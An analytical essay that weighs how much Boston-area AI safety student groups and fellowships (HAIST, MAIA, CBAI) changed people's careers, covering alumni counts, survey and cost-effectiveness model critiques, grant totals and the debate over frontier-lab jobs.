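At least eight named former members of the student groups have gone into AI safety research jobs or doctorates. Seven are Samuel Marks, Xander Davies, Gabriel Wu, Naomi Bashkansky, Nikola Jurković, Benjamin Edelman and Luke Bailey. The eighth is Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research, who describes his career in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, an essay by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Kaufman joined a HAIST reading group as a student and later went on a retreat with HAIST and MAIA, so he was probably a member rather than just a participant in the introductory course.

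By most definitions Bashkansky has since left the field. But the list also omits people whose names aren't public: the CBAI fellows who went to Goodfire and to Constellation or Redwood, and the doctoral student on leave at OpenAI in 2024. Including them gives a minimum of about eleven. None of the eight named people is from MAIA, which reports more than 300 active members, so the true total is probably much higher. A total of several dozen would not be surprising, but there seems to be no published census to confirm this.

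The usual substitutes for a census are all biased. A page of employers' logos lists organisations, not people. Testimonials come from people whom a programme or funder chose to ask. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay acknowledges that LinkedIn profiles overrepresent people who are proud of the programme they attended. Clay compiled 647 profiles of people from nine fellowships, including MATS and ERA but not CBAI's, and warned that fellows are much less likely to list junior programmes than prestigious ones. Student reading groups are presumably listed even less often.

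Clay's figures also show how easily the same person can be counted twice. Of the 647 people, 139 (21.5 per cent) had done at least one other fellowship. The nine programmes' separate totals add up to 665, 18 more than the number of people, probably because some appear under more than one programme. Kaufman likewise went from HAIST to MATS before Redwood hired him, so both programmes can truthfully count him among their alumni.

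### What would have happened anyway

The counterfactual effect of a programme is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If Kaufman would have become a safety researcher anyway, HAIST had no effect on his choice of career. If he would have done something else, the effect was his whole career in safety research. The effect could also be somewhere in between, for example if HAIST led him to start a year earlier.

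Kaufman believes HAIST was "probably fairly counterfactual" for him. He considers a conversation at the retreat with Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, similarly counterfactual for his present job. He also considers his internship at Redwood necessary. All three claims can be true, because removing any one of several necessary steps can prevent the outcome. A funder deciding whether to keep HAIST open could therefore count Kaufman's whole career as its effect. But a funder who added up the careers credited to HAIST and MATS would count his twice.

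The case for giving the programmes a lot of credit rests mainly on early contact with the field and on the influence of peers. Kaufman made most of his close friends at HAIST, and thinks he probably needed to be around clever people who planned to work on AI safety to consider it seriously himself. Max Nadeau, who now makes grants for technical research at Coefficient Giving, had only a vague interest until he met the AI safety community at Harvard and learned that people were already working on the problem. Wu recalls that HAIST students "made sure to bump me to apply to things", including an interpretability bootcamp. The bootcamp introduced him to researchers at Constellation, and he then applied for an internship at Redwood. Wu's account is the most convincing of the three because he can name an application that the encouragement led to.

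An office and a mentor could have similar effects. An office lets students meet the same people every day, and a CBAI fellow gets regular advice that few undergraduates could arrange for themselves. The essay's author suspects that meeting people at a similar stage makes a career change feel realistic to someone who had only read about the subject online.

On the other hand, Harvard and MIT select students who would have had good careers almost anywhere, and the groups attract those who already care about AI. Kaufman had believed from an early age that superintelligence would be frightening. Nadeau decided at school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime. When Wu started at Harvard, before HAIST existed, he received a copy of *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's survival, and joined seven to ten people who met weekly in a dining hall to discuss such threats. If HAIST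 had never been founded, some of those students would probably have kept meeting, and some would have found the same bootcamps and internships.

Later training also deserves part of the credit. Jurković interned at METR and Edelman earned a doctorate. For people like them, a student group may have affected which problems they chose more than whether they became researchers.

The testimonials come from a small circle chosen by the essay's author, who admits to some cherry-picking. Nadeau and Trevor Levin, a CBAI founder who endorses the essay's argument, both work for the funder. Their accounts may still be true, but the essay includes none from students who joined a group and gained little from it.

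### The 2023 survey

When the organisers of the AI Safety Seeding Initiative praised MAIA and AISST in July 2026, they cited a 2023 survey in which university groups were the most common influence on careers. This was almost certainly a survey by Open Philanthropy's capacity-building team, which makes grants to bring more people into work on global catastrophic risks.

The team surveyed people who worked on such risks or seemed likely to, including staff of AI companies and policy organisations. It asked them to list, without prompting, the four influences that had mattered most to their current careers. Of 329 respondents, 82 (25 per cent) named a university group. Sixty-six named 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice, and only six named MATS, which was then quite new.

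A quarter is a high share for an open question that also drew answers such as "my partner". But the team recruited respondents ad hoc, partly through organisations that run training programmes. Respondents knew who was asking, which may have primed them to think of projects Open Philanthropy had funded. The answers mostly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022, so HAIST and MAIA, which began in 2022, can't have contributed much. Many of the university groups must have been effective altruism groups, which encourage students to find the most effective ways of doing good. The essay's author says such groups were a much more common way into AI safety before 2023.

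The survey can't show whether university groups caused people to enter the field, because it covers people who had entered or were on their way into it and has no comparison group of similar students without a university group. AISST could make a better comparison with its own records, because its introductory fellowships turn away about half their applicants. If accepted applicants were much more likely than narrowly rejected ones to be working in AI safety three years later, that would be good evidence that the fellowships had an effect.

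### The Center for AI Safety's model

*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (July 2023) estimates that a student group with a budget of $350,000 would produce 50 more quality-adjusted research years than would have happened without it, or about 140 per $1 million. The estimate comes from a model built for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit.

One such unit is 2,000 hours of work done now by a research scientist of average machine learning ability, at peak productivity, on a subject as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models hard to fool). Other work counts for more or less. An hour of a professor's time counts as ten of a scientist's hours, and an hour of an engineer's or doctoral student's time counts as a tenth of a scientist's hour.

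In the post's simplified example of the method, ten undergraduates each have a 2 per cent chance of becoming a research scientist and working for 58 years. That comes to 1.16 expected research years each, or 11.6 for all ten. If the programme cost $200,000 and none of them would have done relevant research without it, it produced 58 expected research years per $1 million.

The full model starts with 180 research years for the student group. Adjusting for the chance of a research career and the type of job reduces this to 170. Allowing for ability and a shift towards more relevant subjects raises it to 980. Adjusting for productivity, departures from the field and a discount for later work then reduces it to 50. The discount makes research worth 20 per cent less for each year of delay, so work done eight years from now is worth about a sixth as much as the same work done now.

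Nobody can work out a number of alumni from the 50 research years, because in the same model a single very productive scientist, paid for one year to work on a highly relevant subject, generates 84 research years.

The student group in the model is also imaginary. The post calls it a "hypothetical, representative amalgam" of programmes similar to HAIST, MAIA and Stanford's group. The inputs came from anonymous practitioners and the Center's staff, and most were quick guesses that the modellers adjusted for consistency. A HAIST or MAIA organiser may have been among the practitioners, but the post mentions no attendance or alumni data from either group.

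Readers found the inputs hard to trace. One asked which came from the Center's own opinions and which from evidence such as feedback surveys, and how the modellers had estimated differences in ability. Another couldn't see how one scientist could produce 84 research years in a year. The answer was that the model assumed the scientist had ten times the average ability and worked on a subject ten times as relevant, which gives 100 before discounts. A commenter then looked for the tenfold figure in the published code and found ability set to one everywhere.

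The choice of weights matters more than any coding problem. According to the post, the result could differ a thousandfold between two plausible views about which research is relevant. The student group ranks first among the model's four student programmes at a very high discount rate and joint last at a very low one. The 140 is best read as a record of what some people in the field believed in 2023. AI systems have since taken on more research themselves. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* guessed that half of the people who start in AI safety over the next year may never catch up with AI at research. Another participant replied that some university students do useful work within a year of getting involved, which would leave them time to contribute.

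### Results from similar programmes

Clay estimated that about 80 per cent of the fellows in the nine-fellowship dataset were still working in AI safety. Several readers were surprised it was so high. Clay used AI tools and personal judgement to classify jobs quickly, without a formal definition of AI safety work, and called the result directional.

About 20 per cent of the ERA fellows in the dataset later did another fellowship, the highest share among the nine fellowships. This supports leaving the three Boston leaders who went to ERA out of the count of researchers.

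Staying in the field is different from entering it because of a programme. Holton and Yagudin tried to measure how many people entered because of AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into research teams for a few weeks. They traced 101 participants from three camps and found 21 who had published nothing on AI before the camp but had published something afterwards, apart from their camp project. Excluding those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field left eight people (7.9 per cent of those traced) whom the camp had plausibly redirected.

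The pair also surveyed participants from all the camps and got 24 replies. Four said the camp had been pivotal, which is 17 per cent of respondents but only 1.6 per cent of all attendees. Holton and Yagudin estimated the share at 5 to 10 per cent, with 70 per cent confidence. The camp's organisers commissioned the study from Arb Research, whose directors had attended the camp, though Holton investigated independently. Even the eight are only plausible cases, since people who join a safety camp are already interested in safety.

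If CBAI's fellowship redirected people at the same rate, its roughly 60 places would have produced three to six additional researchers by August 2026. The true rate could be higher, because CBAI pays fellows to work full-time for two months, or lower, because the fellowship takes people such as Ching Fang, who already had a doctorate. The contrast between 80 per cent and 5 to 10 per cent is a warning that a programme can have excellent career outcomes and still have changed only a few careers.

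### Grants and cost per researcher

CBAI's main documented funder is Open Philanthropy, which recommends grants that the foundation Good Ventures and other bodies pay. The largest grant was $1,170,000 to run both student groups, according to Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* (2024). Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* (2023) lists $612,470 for MAIA alone. Longterm Wiki's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* also lists a conference grant, and many of the dates below come from the same database.

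| Date | Purpose | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Bootcamps and student research (two grants) | $284,629 | Open Philanthropy |
| February 2023 | MAIA office | $143,751 | Open Philanthropy |
| After February 2023 | HAIST office | $151,678 | Open Philanthropy |
| March 2023 | Outreach and courses, including both groups | $387,741 | Open Philanthropy |
| August 2023 | Workshop for group organisers | $38,220 | Open Philanthropy |
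| November 2023 | Outreach to Harvard students | $550,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| December 2023 | MAIA running costs and office | $612,470 | Good Ventures |
| December 2023 | Workshop for group organisers | $66,950 | Open Philanthropy |
| July 2024 | Workshop for group organisers | $78,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| October 2024 | AISST and MAIA running costs | $1,170,000 | Good Ventures |
| December 2024 | Cybersecurity bootcamp | $42,807 | Open Philanthropy |
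| May 2025 | Summer research fellowship | $350,000 | Good Ventures |
| May 2025 | Conference on artificial general intelligence | $140,000 | Longterm Wiki |

The total is $4,016,246. Grantable's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative Inc*, which draws on tax filings, lists about $3.5 million from three payers in 2023 and 2024. This is almost certainly the same money as the entries above for those two years, which come to within $1,000 of that sum. According to Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Effective Altruism*, a further $250,000 for a HAIST office went to the Centre for Effective Altruism in August 2022, before CBAI existed. That grant is not part of CBAI's total, but it does count towards the cost of the Harvard group from its beginning.

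These grants are not the full cost of the programmes. The list stops in May 2025, before the 2026 fellowships, and leaves out unpaid work by student organisers. But it includes workshops for people from other universities, who would not become Boston alumni.

The cost of each additional researcher depends heavily on how much credit the programmes deserve. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the programmes spent $3 million and 30 participants went on to careers in AI safety research. If none of the 30 would have done so otherwise, each additional researcher cost $100,000. If the programmes deserve 30 per cent of the credit, they added the equivalent of nine researchers at about $333,000 each. At 10 per cent, they added three at $1 million each. Both starting figures are assumptions. The documented grants total more than $3 million, and 30 is almost four times the number of named people.

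For comparison, Holton and Yagudin estimated that a charitable funder pays about $80,000 a year to support an existing safety researcher. If the Boston programmes in this example deserved full credit, they would be a bargain, because producing a researcher's whole career would cost little more than a year of that support. At 10 per cent credit, the cost of producing one researcher would support an existing one for more than twelve years. Holton and Yagudin add that new researchers are worth less if the field lacks the money to employ them.

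### The dispute over frontier lab jobs

All these estimates assume that another researcher is good, which is controversial when the researcher joins a frontier lab. The labs employ many safety researchers, but they also build the systems that people in AI safety worry about. In 2022, HAIST itself warned about the risk of speeding up AI.

A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* argued that earlier efforts to interest people in AI risk had led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and so had probably done more harm than good. The essay's author replied that anyone who blames those efforts for the labs should also credit them with the wider movement to prevent catastrophe. Another participant was wary of programmes that send people to places which reward them for building more powerful AI.

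Supporters of lab jobs point out that far fewer people work on safety than on capabilities. One commenter imagined 10,000 people improving AI's abilities and 1,000 working on safety. If a programme sent 500 people into each, the ratio would fall from 10:1 to 7:1. A commenter from MATS reported that its alumni hold eight safety jobs for every job in capabilities. This reasoning works only if the two kinds of work are separate. Research that makes current models more reliable can also help a company sell them and build the next ones sooner.

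The best argument for working inside a lab is access. Even UK AISI, with government backing, does not learn how companies train their leading models, whereas an alignment researcher on staff may be able to change that training. This argument applies to safety staff, not to everyone a lab hires. Clay estimated that about 30 of the 647 fellows worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams, and it would be hard to call those jobs successes for AI safety without knowing more about them.

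Of the eight named Boston alumni, Marks works at Anthropic, Wu works at OpenAI and Bashkansky used to work there. If jobs at frontier labs don't count, the total falls from eight to five.
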